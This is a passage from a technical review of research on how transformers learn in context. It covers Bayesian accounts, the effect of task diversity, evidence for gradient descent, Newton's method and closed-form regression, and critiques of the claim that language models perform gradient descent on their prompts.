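If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the rival concept's relative weight approaches zero. This happens when the evidence in each example, summed over its tokens, exceeds the largest error that the unnatural joins between examples can cause. For instance, if each example favours the right concept by 1 nat and the joins can favour the rival by at most 0.4, the rival loses at least 0.6 nats per example. After ten examples, its relative weight has fallen by a factor of at least about 400. If this happens to every rival, the prediction error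 approaches its lowest possible value as the number of examples grows. If concepts vary continuously and the condition fails, the error still falls as the individual examples get longer, so the text of the inputs provides evidence about the task along with the labels.

A large number of possible tasks is not a great obstacle either. With $N$ equally likely tasks, the average gives any text at least $1/N$ of the probability that the right task alone would give it. Not knowing the task therefore adds at most $\ln N$ nats to the total loss on the text. For a million tasks, this is 13.8 nats, or 0.014 nats per token over a thousand tokens. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes a later bound of the same form for mixtures of transformers.

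Xie and colleagues also trained networks on a small artificial data set with this structure. Both LSTMs and transformers learned in context, so this kind of inference doesn't depend on attention. In-context learning did depend on the hidden concepts in the training data, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. As with GPT-3, the order of the examples affected accuracy, and in some settings the networks did better with no examples than with a few.

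The theory assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly, so it can't explain the finding that larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss. It also assumes that the concept behind the prompt is among those in the training data, so it doesn't cover new tasks.

### Random labels and flipped labels

The first prominent tests on language models altered the labels in the demonstrations. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy on many classification tasks hardly fell, even for GPT-3. This suggested that the demonstrations mainly showed what kind of text and which labels to expect, and that the model could already match the two. A year later, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels instead. Small models mostly kept to the normal meaning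 of the labels, while larger ones such as PaLM followed the flipped rule. Both results concern models that are now several generations old.

The formula can accommodate both Min's and Wei's results, although they look contradictory. With 16 randomly labelled demonstrations in the earlier example of two labelling tasks, the flipped task becomes more probable than the normal one whenever flipped labels outnumber normal ones by two or more. This happens in 40% of prompts, so random labels would badly hurt the performance of a model with these numbers. If demonstrations obey their rule only 60% of the time, each label shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 instead of 9. Flipped labels must then outnumber normal ones by at least eight, which happens in under 4% of prompts. Min's results fit a model that treats labels as weak evidence, and Wei's fit one that treats them as strong evidence.

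This flexibility weakens the account because nobody knows a language model's prior or the label reliability it assumes, so both can be chosen after the fact to fit either result. A stricter test needs a training set whose tasks the experimenter can list. Neither study identified the attention heads behind the switch to flipped labels.

### Regression with a known list of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used Garg's kind of prompt, with eight numbers per input, up to 16 examples and noise in the targets (variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$). But they took the weight vectors from a fixed list $w^{(1)}, \ldots, w^{(T)}$, which they drew once from a normal distribution before training. $T$ is the task diversity. Each training sequence used one vector from the list with new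 inputs and noise.

The estimator with the lowest possible training loss is the Bayesian average over the list:

$$\hat w_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \pi_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \pi_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j} \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

A vector gets a high weight if it fits the examples well. The best estimator for vectors drawn afresh from the normal distribution is ridge regression:

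$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \big(X^{\top} X + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ holds the targets. Ridge regression is also a Bayesian average, over every possible weight vector.

Suppose each input is a single number, the list contains only the weights 1 and 3, and the prompt comes from a new task with a weight of 2.2. For simplicity, every example is (1, 2.2).

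| Examples | Average over the list | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.15 |

More examples make the first estimator surer of the wrong answer, because 3 is the closest weight it knows. Ridge regression approaches 2.2.

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on lists of tasks of different lengths. With up to about 64 tasks, a transformer's error closely matched that of the average over the list. It did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones, as the account predicts. With more tasks, it moved away from that average and towards ridge regression. It then did much better on new tasks than the average over the list, but its training loss was higher than it could have been.

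This shift is gradual, so they located the threshold by adding training data while keeping the list of tasks fixed. Training on more sequences per task moved the transformer's predictions closer to the average over the list below the threshold, and closer to ridge regression above it. The change came between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), whether the extra data came from larger batches or more steps.

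A transformer might lack the capacity to store thousands of vectors precisely. Its prior would then be a set of blurred points, which would help with new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by giving the average over the list the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. They also trained a smaller network for two million steps to check whether the transformer had just been trained too briefly. With few tasks, the smaller network came close to ridge regression early on and then drifted back towards the average over the list. Above its threshold, which lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, it was still approaching ridge regression when training ended.

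The threshold rises slowly as the problem grows. It was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 input numbers, while the number of vectors needed to cover the space of possible tasks rises exponentially. So the transformers didn't succeed because their lists came close to covering everything. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold, and extra layers raised it in the small network. This fits the idea that a network with less room to memorise generalises sooner. (Good performance on new tasks can arrive well before the threshold, as it probably did in Garg's transformer with 10,000 training vectors.)

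Raventós and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can't be fully explained as Bayesian inference over the training tasks. For a transformer above the threshold, this rules out the simplest version of the account, in which the model only recognises tasks from its training. They call such a transformer "non-Bayesian", but the term is accurate only with respect to the training tasks, because the formula still describes the transformer's predictions if the sum runs over all weight vectors, including ones not used in training.

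### Why training moves from one estimator to the other

It remains odd that gradient descent should pass over a solution with a lower training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat a transformer's prediction as a mixture of a memorising predictor, which averages over the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which averages over the distribution those tasks came from. The memorising predictor's share is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, with

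$$\eta = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the program and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and a third inside $\Delta K$, come from fitting the formula to the transformers' predictions.

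Early in training $N$ is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, memorising's advantage in loss accumulates and the network shifts towards it. The switch comes at $N^* = (\Delta K / \gamma \Delta L)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling $\Delta K$ and halving $\Delta L$ would delay the switch by a factor of 16. Adding training tasks raises $\Delta K$ and lowers $\Delta L$, so with enough tasks the switch may lie beyond any realistic amount of training.

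The formula tracks the transformers' behaviour closely with only three fitted constants. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on regression, on classification and on guessing the contents of an urn from a series of draws, in 72 configurations with 11 training runs each. In regression it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. But the fit covers only prompts from the training tasks, and the complexity estimate needed a manual correction in three configurations. The shift towards memorising also levelled off earlier than the formula predicts when the learning rate was constant.

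They also dispute the threshold. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer generalised throughout 100,000 steps and kept getting closer to ridge regression, but it approached the memorising predictor even faster. They infer that it would eventually memorise. Raventós and colleagues used different networks, and even their small one crossed its threshold at 2,048 tasks or more, so these runs don't refute the claim about much larger numbers of tasks.

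### Two circuits for the same prediction

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these findings and also examine the networks' internals. Their two-layer transformers read sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each defined by a table of the probabilities of moving between ten states. A network can memorise the tables and identify the one in use, or it can instead count which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

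The network's behaviour depended on two thresholds in the number of chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, it memorised. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000, it first learned to count and later switched to memorising. Above that, by extrapolation, it would keep counting indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on whether the model learns the counting circuit or memorises the chains first. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with each added chain. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting circuit, this threshold roughly doubled. When they supplied the identity of the chain directly, which speeds up memorising, it rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, mainly on how many tables the last MLP can retrieve.

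The counting circuit is an induction head that averages over everything that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Memorising uses a different circuit, called a task recognition head. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The last MLP combines this average, the *task vector*, with the current state to produce the probabilities of the next state. Inserting the task vector from a sequence of chain B while the network was reading chain A made the network predict according to B's table. Linear probes suggested that the vector encodes the probability of each known chain, $p(\tau \mid \text{prompt})$ in the formula.

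A task recognition head can also handle tasks it wasn't trained on. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified version that can't form an induction head. When it was trained on enough different chains and its task vector had at least about 100 numbers (one for each entry in a table), its predictions on new chains were nearly the same as the counting circuit's.

Two different circuits can therefore produce the same Bayesian average, so we can't tell which one a network uses just because its outputs match that average. Similarly, a transformer that matches ridge regression might invert a matrix or take many gradient steps, and whether it is optimising anything may depend on which method it uses.

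## Which algorithm transformers trained on regression run

The statement that a transformer runs a particular algorithm can mean three things, and much of the disagreement about regression comes from treating them as one:

- On prompts like those in training, the transformer makes the same predictions as the algorithm.
- Its layers pass through the algorithm's intermediate steps.
- It still behaves like the algorithm on data unlike its training data.

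The earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) show that different algorithms can make the same predictions on one prompt. Two gradient steps with $\eta = 0.2$ take $W$ from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. Ridge regression with a penalty of 5/3 also gives $W = 10/(5 + 5/3) = 1.5$, so the two methods agree for every query on this prompt, although ridge regression never passes through $W = 1$. If the inputs are three times larger and $y = 2x$ still holds, ridge regression with the same penalty gives $W = 1.93$, while the same two gradient steps give $W = -22.5$.

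### Which estimator the predictions match

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, compared a transformer's predictions with those of several textbook methods. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples of a noise-free linear function of eight numbers, and the best transformer they tried had 16 layers. The methods were least squares, ridge regression, averages over the three nearest examples, one gradient step on all the examples together, and a single pass with one gradient step per example.

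Least squares matched the transformer's predictions far better than the other methods did, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The match held even with fewer than eight examples, where least squares uses the shortest weight vector that fits them. To check that the match did not depend on particular queries, Akyürek and colleagues gave the transformer many queries after the same examples, fitted a linear model to its answers, and found that the resulting weights were again closest to those of least squares.

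When they added noise to the training data, the best match changed to ridge regression. In all five settings they tried, the penalty that fitted best was the one derived from Bayes' rule, which is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights. When this ratio was 1/4, the transformer's predictions differed on average by 0.00003 from those of ridge regression with a penalty of 1/4, and by 0.0015 from those of least squares.

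The algorithm a transformer most resembled also depended on its depth. On noise-free data, a one-layer transformer was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Ridge regression is not the best method for noise-free data, so the shallower networks must have been limited by what they could compute.

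The candidate algorithms included one full gradient step but not several, so the comparison doesn't establish that transformers switch from one algorithm to another as they get deeper. Like ridge regression, a few gradient steps from zero leave the weights too small, especially in the directions where the inputs vary least. A four-layer network that takes four gradient steps could therefore look like ridge regression in this comparison.

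### What probes recover along the way

To find out how the transformer reaches its answer, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to recover two quantities from the activations of a 16-layer network that solved four-dimensional problems. The sum of $y_i x_i$ over the examples, $X^{\top}y$, became recoverable at around layer 7, and the least-squares weights at around layer 12.

Small neural network probes worked better here than linear ones, but they can also do more of the computation themselves. Two results suggest that the transformer still did most of it. The probes failed on the input layer, where the same examples are present in raw form. They also recovered $X^{\top}y$ much less well from a control network that had trained with the same weight vector in every prompt and so had nothing to learn from the examples.

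The order in which $X^{\top}y$ and the least-squares weights appear is weak evidence about which algorithm the network runs. Gradient descent from zero computes a multiple of $X^{\top}y$ in its first step and then approaches the least-squares weights. The closed-form solution multiplies $X^{\top}y$ by an inverse matrix to get the same weights. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can implement either method, but their construction for the closed form needs vectors whose length grows with the square of the number of inputs. Trained networks came close to ridge regression with vectors of length 16 for eight inputs and 32 for sixteen, so they must use a method that works with shorter vectors.

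### GD++ and the objection to it

Plain gradient descent fitted a single layer of linear attention but not the deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained, whose inferred linear models pointed in somewhat different directions. GD++ closes this gap by changing the inputs as well as the targets. Besides its gradient step, each layer applies

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma \sum_{i} (x_i \cdot x_j)\, x_i$$

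to every input, including the query. This is linear attention with the inputs themselves as values, so the layer needs no new machinery.

The update shrinks inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and $\gamma$ times the number of examples is 0.1. The update multiplies the inputs by 0.6 in the first direction and 0.9 in the second, so the variances become 1.44 and 0.81. The function is still linear in the new inputs, with correspondingly larger weights. Because the variances are now closer, a single step size suits both directions better. With the best step size for each set of inputs, a gradient step on the original inputs leaves 60% of the error in each direction, while a step on the new inputs leaves 28%.

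GD++ fitted the deeper networks almost perfectly. One can object that von Oswald and colleagues introduced it only after plain gradient descent had failed, and that it gave them an extra parameter to tune, $\gamma$. With enough tunable parameters, some variant of gradient descent will fit almost any network that solves regression well. It may also seem suspicious that GD++ appears in deep networks but not in a single layer, if it works so much better than plain gradient descent.

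On the second point, the update would have no effect on a one-layer network's prediction, because changing the inputs helps only if a later layer uses them. The first point is harder to dismiss. The update has a clear purpose and only one adjustable number, but the researchers chose the formula for deeper networks because it fitted. Even when the fit is just as good, this is weaker evidence than they had for the single layer, where the trained weights matched a construction derived from the mathematics of gradient descent.

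### Error by layer and Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, asked how fast the error falls from layer to layer. They trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention and multilayer perceptrons on Garg's task, with 20 input variables and up to 40 examples. They then fitted a separate linear readout to the activations after each layer to get a prediction at each depth.

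They compared these predictions with gradient descent and with a form of Newton's method that improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^{\top}X$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad \hat w_k = M_k X^{\top} y$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S = 5$ and $X^{\top}y = 10$, so $M$ should approach 0.2. Starting from $M_0 = 0.1$, the first iteration gives $0.2 - 0.1 \times 5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$. For an input of 3, the correct prediction is 6. The table compares the predictions from this iteration with those of gradient descent from the same starting point.

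| Further iterations | Newton's method | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.625 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 5.977 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.9999 | 5.8125 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares it (as a fraction of the right answer), so an error of 1/2 becomes 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. A fourth iteration of Newton's method brings the error to 1/65,536, which gradient descent takes 16 steps to reach from an error of 1. Each further Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to match it.

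From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer of the transformer improved the prediction about as much as three iterations of Newton's method. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match successive layers, and matching the progress of a single layer could take hundreds. By the last few layers, both the transformer and Newton's method had nearly reached the least-squares answer.

Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder for gradient descent by giving the inputs variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others, with the directions chosen at random for each prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer did about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on ordinary inputs. Ahn's preconditioned gradient descent can't explain this, because it builds one fixed set of step sizes into the weights, and here the right step sizes change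 with every prompt.

This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but it doesn't single out Newton's method. BFGS, which builds up its estimate of the inverse from successive gradients, improved at a similar rate to the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They also proved that a transformer can run $k$ iterations of Newton's method in $k + 8$ layers. With that construction, 12 layers would run only four iterations, while the trained network matched 21, so the network is not following the construction. Since the comparison uses predictions from each layer, it shows that the network improves at the rate of a second-order method, but not that it computes the matrices $M_k$.

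The disagreement with GD++ is also smaller than the names suggest. After $k$ steps of plain gradient descent, the answer contains powers of $S$ only up to about $k$, whereas Newton's method doubles the highest power with each iteration. GD++ resembles Newton's method in this respect, because changing the inputs once turns $S$ into an expression that contains $S^3$, and changing them again brings in $S^9$. Fu and colleagues note a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and converge at the same rate, so whether to call such a procedure gradient descent is mostly a matter of taste.

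The rate depends on the architecture. An LSTM trained on the same task was only about as accurate as five iterations of Newton's method, and its predictions did not improve from layer to layer. It also fitted recent examples better than early ones, as does a method that takes one gradient step on each example in turn. One would expect this of a network that can't look back at earlier examples.

### A closed-form solution from layer normalisation

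Newton's method and gradient descent both approximate an inverse through repeated multiplication and addition, the only operations that attention without a softmax can perform. But most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation. A network can use that division to solve a regression problem directly.

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, worked this out for a single input variable. The least-squares prediction for an input $u$ is

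$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over the examples, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the targets. Everything except the division by $V$ is multiplication and addition. To divide, the network can place $V$ and $-V$ in a vector next to much smaller numbers. The vector (4, 0.02, −0.02, −4), for example, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.83, almost all of which comes from the two large entries. Layer normalisation turns 0.02 into about 0.0071, which is 0.02/4 times a constant ($\sqrt 2$) that a later layer can remove.

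A network with two layers of linear attention and four numbers per token can do the whole calculation. Hagiwara trained ten such networks on prompts of 50 noisy examples, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. If a network divides by $V$ in this way, the factor by which its last layer normalisation scales the vector should correlate with $1/V$. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten networks. In one of these, a single entry of the final vectors correlated with the least-squares prediction at −0.99, and the output weight reverses the sign.

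In the other eight, the correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.73. The most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.51, and another with a correlation of 0.10 was about as accurate as the more accurate of the two that clearly divided by $V$. Networks of the same design, trained on the same kind of data, can therefore make nearly the same predictions in different ways, so we should be wary of inferring a single algorithm from one trained network. The setting was also unusually favourable to the closed-form solution, because Hagiwara trained the networks to reproduce the least-squares answers instead of the noisy targets.

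### Inputs from directions absent in training

Least squares works in any direction of the input space. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether transformers do too. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on prompts of 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs, much as in Garg's experiment, but drew all the training inputs from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the transformer on prompts with inputs from this subspace, from the 10 dimensions at right angles to it, or from all 20 dimensions.

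The transformer did well on inputs from the training subspace but had very high error on inputs from the other 10 directions, even though least squares solves both kinds of prompt equally easily. When Hill and colleagues blended the two kinds of input, the error rose gradually with the share of unfamiliar directions. The transformer's errors also differed from those of least squares applied only to the familiar part of each input, so it was not simply ignoring the unfamiliar directions.

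They repeated the experiment with inputs from all 20 dimensions but with the weight vectors $w$ restricted to a 10-dimensional subspace. The results were very similar, but probably for a different reason. Restricting the weights favours a prior that assigns zero probability to any $w$ outside the subspace, and a network that learns this prior has to fail on tasks with $w$ outside it.

With restricted inputs, some of the transformer's weights apply only to directions that never occur in training. These weights don't affect the loss, so training doesn't move them towards useful values. The network could run a good algorithm on familiar inputs and still fail on others, because these weights would add noise to the calculation. The experiment doesn't show which algorithm the network runs on familiar prompts, but it rules out the idea that training on regression produces a general least-squares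 solver. Garg's transformer, which handled a query unlike the examples before it, had trained on inputs from every direction.

Hill and colleagues also argue from familiar data, in which the error of least squares is several orders of magnitude below the transformer's once a prompt has more than 20 examples. This gap rules out exact least squares, but not a second-order method that stops early. Without noise, least squares is exact apart from rounding, so any approximate method has a much larger error. Their ridge regression baseline also fell short by orders of magnitude.

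They also found that familiar prompts produce a distinctive pattern in the residual stream, which they call a spectral signature. For each prompt, they took the final vectors at all the inputs and computed the directions in which these vectors vary most. For prompts from the training subspace, the two main directions were almost the same every time and accounted for nearly all of the vectors' length. For unfamiliar prompts, the directions changed from prompt to prompt and the variation was spread more widely. A simple test based on the two main directions accepted 94% of familiar prompts and only 19% of those with inputs from the other 10 dimensions. For a transformer trained on all 20 dimensions, it accepted over 90% of both. A weaker signature was also associated with higher error. The signature could thus be used to detect prompts outside the training data, but not to identify which algorithm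 the network runs on the prompts it handles well.

### Why precision stops improving

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* that the precision of transformers on least-squares problems levelled off beyond some depth. If every layer performed another step of an iterative algorithm, precision should keep improving as layers are added. Like Hill and colleagues, they also found that accuracy suffered on unfamiliar data, in this case when the targets differed from those in training.

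Fu and colleagues' transformer also made slower progress in its last layers. They suspect this is because the error is by then so small that reducing it further hardly changes the training loss. Liu and colleagues found a limit in the architecture as well. They broke gradient descent and Newton's method down into three operations: copying numbers between positions, applying a linear map, and multiplying numbers. Softmax attention was poor at precise multiplication. They replaced it with a layer called BaseConv, which multiplies two linear functions of its input directly, and showed that with suitable weights this layer can run gradient descent to high precision.

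The network still did not learn those weights when it was trained only on the final answers. Even a single gradient step was hard to learn precisely with the standard optimiser until Liu and colleagues changed how the learning rate adapts during training. When they then trained the network on the iterations of gradient descent and applied it repeatedly, it was both precise and general. It did much better than a transformer on simple differential equations unlike those in training. A network can evidently learn gradient descent in the full sense, but this one had the right kind of layer and was trained on the steps themselves.

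### What holds for which network

The answer depends on the architecture as follows.

| Network | Same predictions | Same steps | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of linear attention | Yes, one gradient step | Yes, the weights match | Yes, on larger inputs |
| Several layers of linear attention | Yes, GD++ | Probably, but the formula came after the data | Close agreement in the few tests made |
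| Two layers of linear attention with layer normalisation, one input variable | Yes, least squares | Closed form in two of ten networks | Not tested |
| GPT-2 type, with softmax and multilayer perceptrons | Yes, least squares or ridge regression, to limited precision | Rate of a second-order method, exact steps unknown | No, if the inputs or weights lie in new directions |

The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent is therefore literally true only of the simplest network in the table. For GPT-2-type networks, the evidence supports little more than that they approximate least squares on familiar kinds of data, using a method that converges much faster than gradient descent. How far they generalise also depends on their training data. Raventós and colleagues found that task diversity determined whether models memorised or generalised, and the directions of the inputs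 and weights made a similar difference here.

Language models are much closer to GPT-2-style transformers than to a single layer of linear attention. They also train on text, where researchers can't compute a least-squares solution to compare with the model's output.

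## Whether language models perform gradient descent on their prompts

In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that GPT models trained only on text learn from their prompts by gradient descent. They supported the claim with algebra and a comparison between in-context learning and fine-tuning, which further trains a model's weights on examples of a task.

### Attention written as a change of weights

The algebra starts from the equivalence that von Oswald's construction also uses. Gradient descent on a linear layer with initial weights $W_0$ changes its output for a new input $x$ by a sum with the form of linear attention:

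$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The values $e_i$ are error signals. Each is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on example $i$, multiplied by minus the learning rate.

Dai and colleagues then went in the opposite direction, from attention to a weight update. They dropped the softmax and the scaling from an attention head, and separated the tokens of the question from those of the demonstrations, the worked examples in the prompt:

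$$\text{output} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{question}} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{demonstrations}} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = (W_{\text{zero}} + \Delta W)\,q, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{demonstrations}} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Here $W_{\text{zero}}$ is the matrix the head would apply to its query if the prompt contained no demonstrations. The demonstrations have the same effect as adding $\Delta W$ to this matrix. Dai and colleagues call the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients", by analogy with the first formula.

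The equation is correct for linear attention, but the analogy omits the error term that makes a weight update gradient descent. In the first formula, $e_i$ depends on how wrong the layer was on example $i$. In the second, $v_i$ is $W_V$ times the residual stream at a demonstration token, and nothing in the derivation makes it an error. Dai and colleagues don't identify a loss whose gradient would be $v_i$, and the equation holds for any matrices $W_V$ and $W_K$, including random ones. In von Oswald's construction, by contrast, the value matrix has specific entries that compute $W_0 x_i - y_i$, the error on example $i$ under a stated loss.

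Dropping the softmax also matters. With a softmax, attention to the demonstrations reduces attention to the question's own tokens, so the first term no longer equals what the head would compute without demonstrations. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complicated way than their approximation.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification tasks. In one condition, the prompt contained up to 32 demonstrations. In the other, it contained none, but the model was first fine-tuned with one gradient step on each of the same demonstrations, in the same order. Fine-tuning could change only the key and value matrices. The smaller model's accuracy averaged about 55% without demonstrations or fine-tuning, 64% after fine-tuning and just over 75% with demonstrations in the prompt.

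Dai and colleagues then measured how similar the two methods were:

- Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.
- Both methods changed the output of the attention layers. The cosine similarity between the two changes averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, against about zero for random changes.
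- In the smaller model, the attention that the question's tokens received during in-context learning was closer to that of the fine-tuned model (a cosine similarity of 0.44) than to that of the original model (0.34).

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because in-context learning gave the right answer so often. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model answered 92.7% of questions correctly with demonstrations, so it is unsurprising that it also corrected 91.8% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected. Demonstrations raised accuracy on these reviews by 22 percentage points, compared with only 3 for fine-tuning.

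Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new attention layer. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which adds a fading average of past gradients to each step, so they added a fading average of past values to attention. In models with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They took the improvement as further support for the analogy, but the change makes the model rely more on recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models. The improvement could therefore have occurred even if the analogy were wrong.

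### Untrained models score about as well

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison and found a flaw in the measure of attention output. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output to length 1 before computing how much it changed. Suppose two unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$ are added separately to the original output $z$, each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$ and at right angles to it. Both sums are twice as long as $z$, so after rescaling, the two changes point in the directions $r - z$ and $r' - z$. The shared term $-z$ alone gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25, which is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

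The measure of attention weights had a different problem. It compared the weights rather than the changes in them. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes instead.

As a control, they also ran the same comparison on models with random weights. These models can't learn from demonstrations, so any similarity between their two conditions can't come from a learning algorithm acquired in training. The table gives averages over the five tasks for which they published results for untrained models.

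| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, except for embeddings and layer normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Entirely random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones. This is true for attention output, but for attention weights the trained model scores higher on average, mostly because of a single task. The control therefore removes one of Dai's two main similarity measures as evidence and leaves the other as weak evidence.

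### Fine-tuning one layer at a time

Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason to expect in-context learning to differ from fine-tuning. During in-context learning, a layer's output can depend only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers above it, because it is computed from the loss at the end of the network.

They designed a version of fine-tuning without this problem. After each attention layer, they applied the model's final linear map to the activations to get an early prediction of the next token, then used the loss of that prediction to update that layer alone. Averaged over the six tasks, similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for the changes in attention output and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the changes in attention weights.

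These scores are still low, and the layer-by-layer method may have improved them only because its much larger gradients changed the model more. Deutch and colleagues did not tune its learning rate separately, and they say they could not rule out such side effects. The changes it produced also had little in common with those of ordinary fine-tuning (a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to 0.2 on most tasks), so it doesn't just approximate the original method.

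### Two claims under one name

Deutch and colleagues point out that Dai and von Oswald mean different things by gradient descent. Von Oswald's transformers take gradient steps on a small linear model that exists only in the activations, and the gradient of its loss is a short formula. Dai's claim is about gradients of the language model's loss with respect to its own weights, which would take a long calculation through every layer. Evidence against Dai's claim therefore doesn't count against a small inner model, and finding such a model in regression gives Dai's claim little support.

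Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) also point out, in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, that Garg, Akyürek and von Oswald trained transformers directly for in-context learning on the family of functions they tested, whereas a language model acquires the ability from text. The regression experiments therefore show what a transformer can do, but aren't enough to establish how language models learn in context.

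This argument is sound, but some of the evidence Shen and colleagues add is weaker. They calculate that von Oswald's construction, at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, and show that LLaMA's matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. But in a linear attention network like the one in the construction, one can remove the zeros without changing the outputs by rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix to match. They also find that the language model GPT-J was about equally good at in-context learning at several points late in training, although its weights kept changing. This rules out the idea that in-context learning needs one exact set of weights, but the gradient-descent account doesn't depend on that idea.

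### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues' best-known objection is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, while ordinary gradient descent does not, because it averages the gradient over all the examples before each step. If the two were the same algorithm, reordering the examples would affect both in the same way.

To measure the difference, they gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders and recorded how much its output probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same articles in the same orders. The probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

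Deutch and colleagues reply that the objection no longer applies if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as Dai's fine-tuning did. For example, suppose a model predicts $wx$ and is trained on two examples, (1, 2) and (1, 4), with half the squared error as its loss and a step size of 0.5. Starting from $w = 0$, one step on the average loss gives $w = 1.5$ in either order. One step per example gives $w = 2.5$ if (1, 2) comes first and $w = 2$ if (1, 4) comes first.

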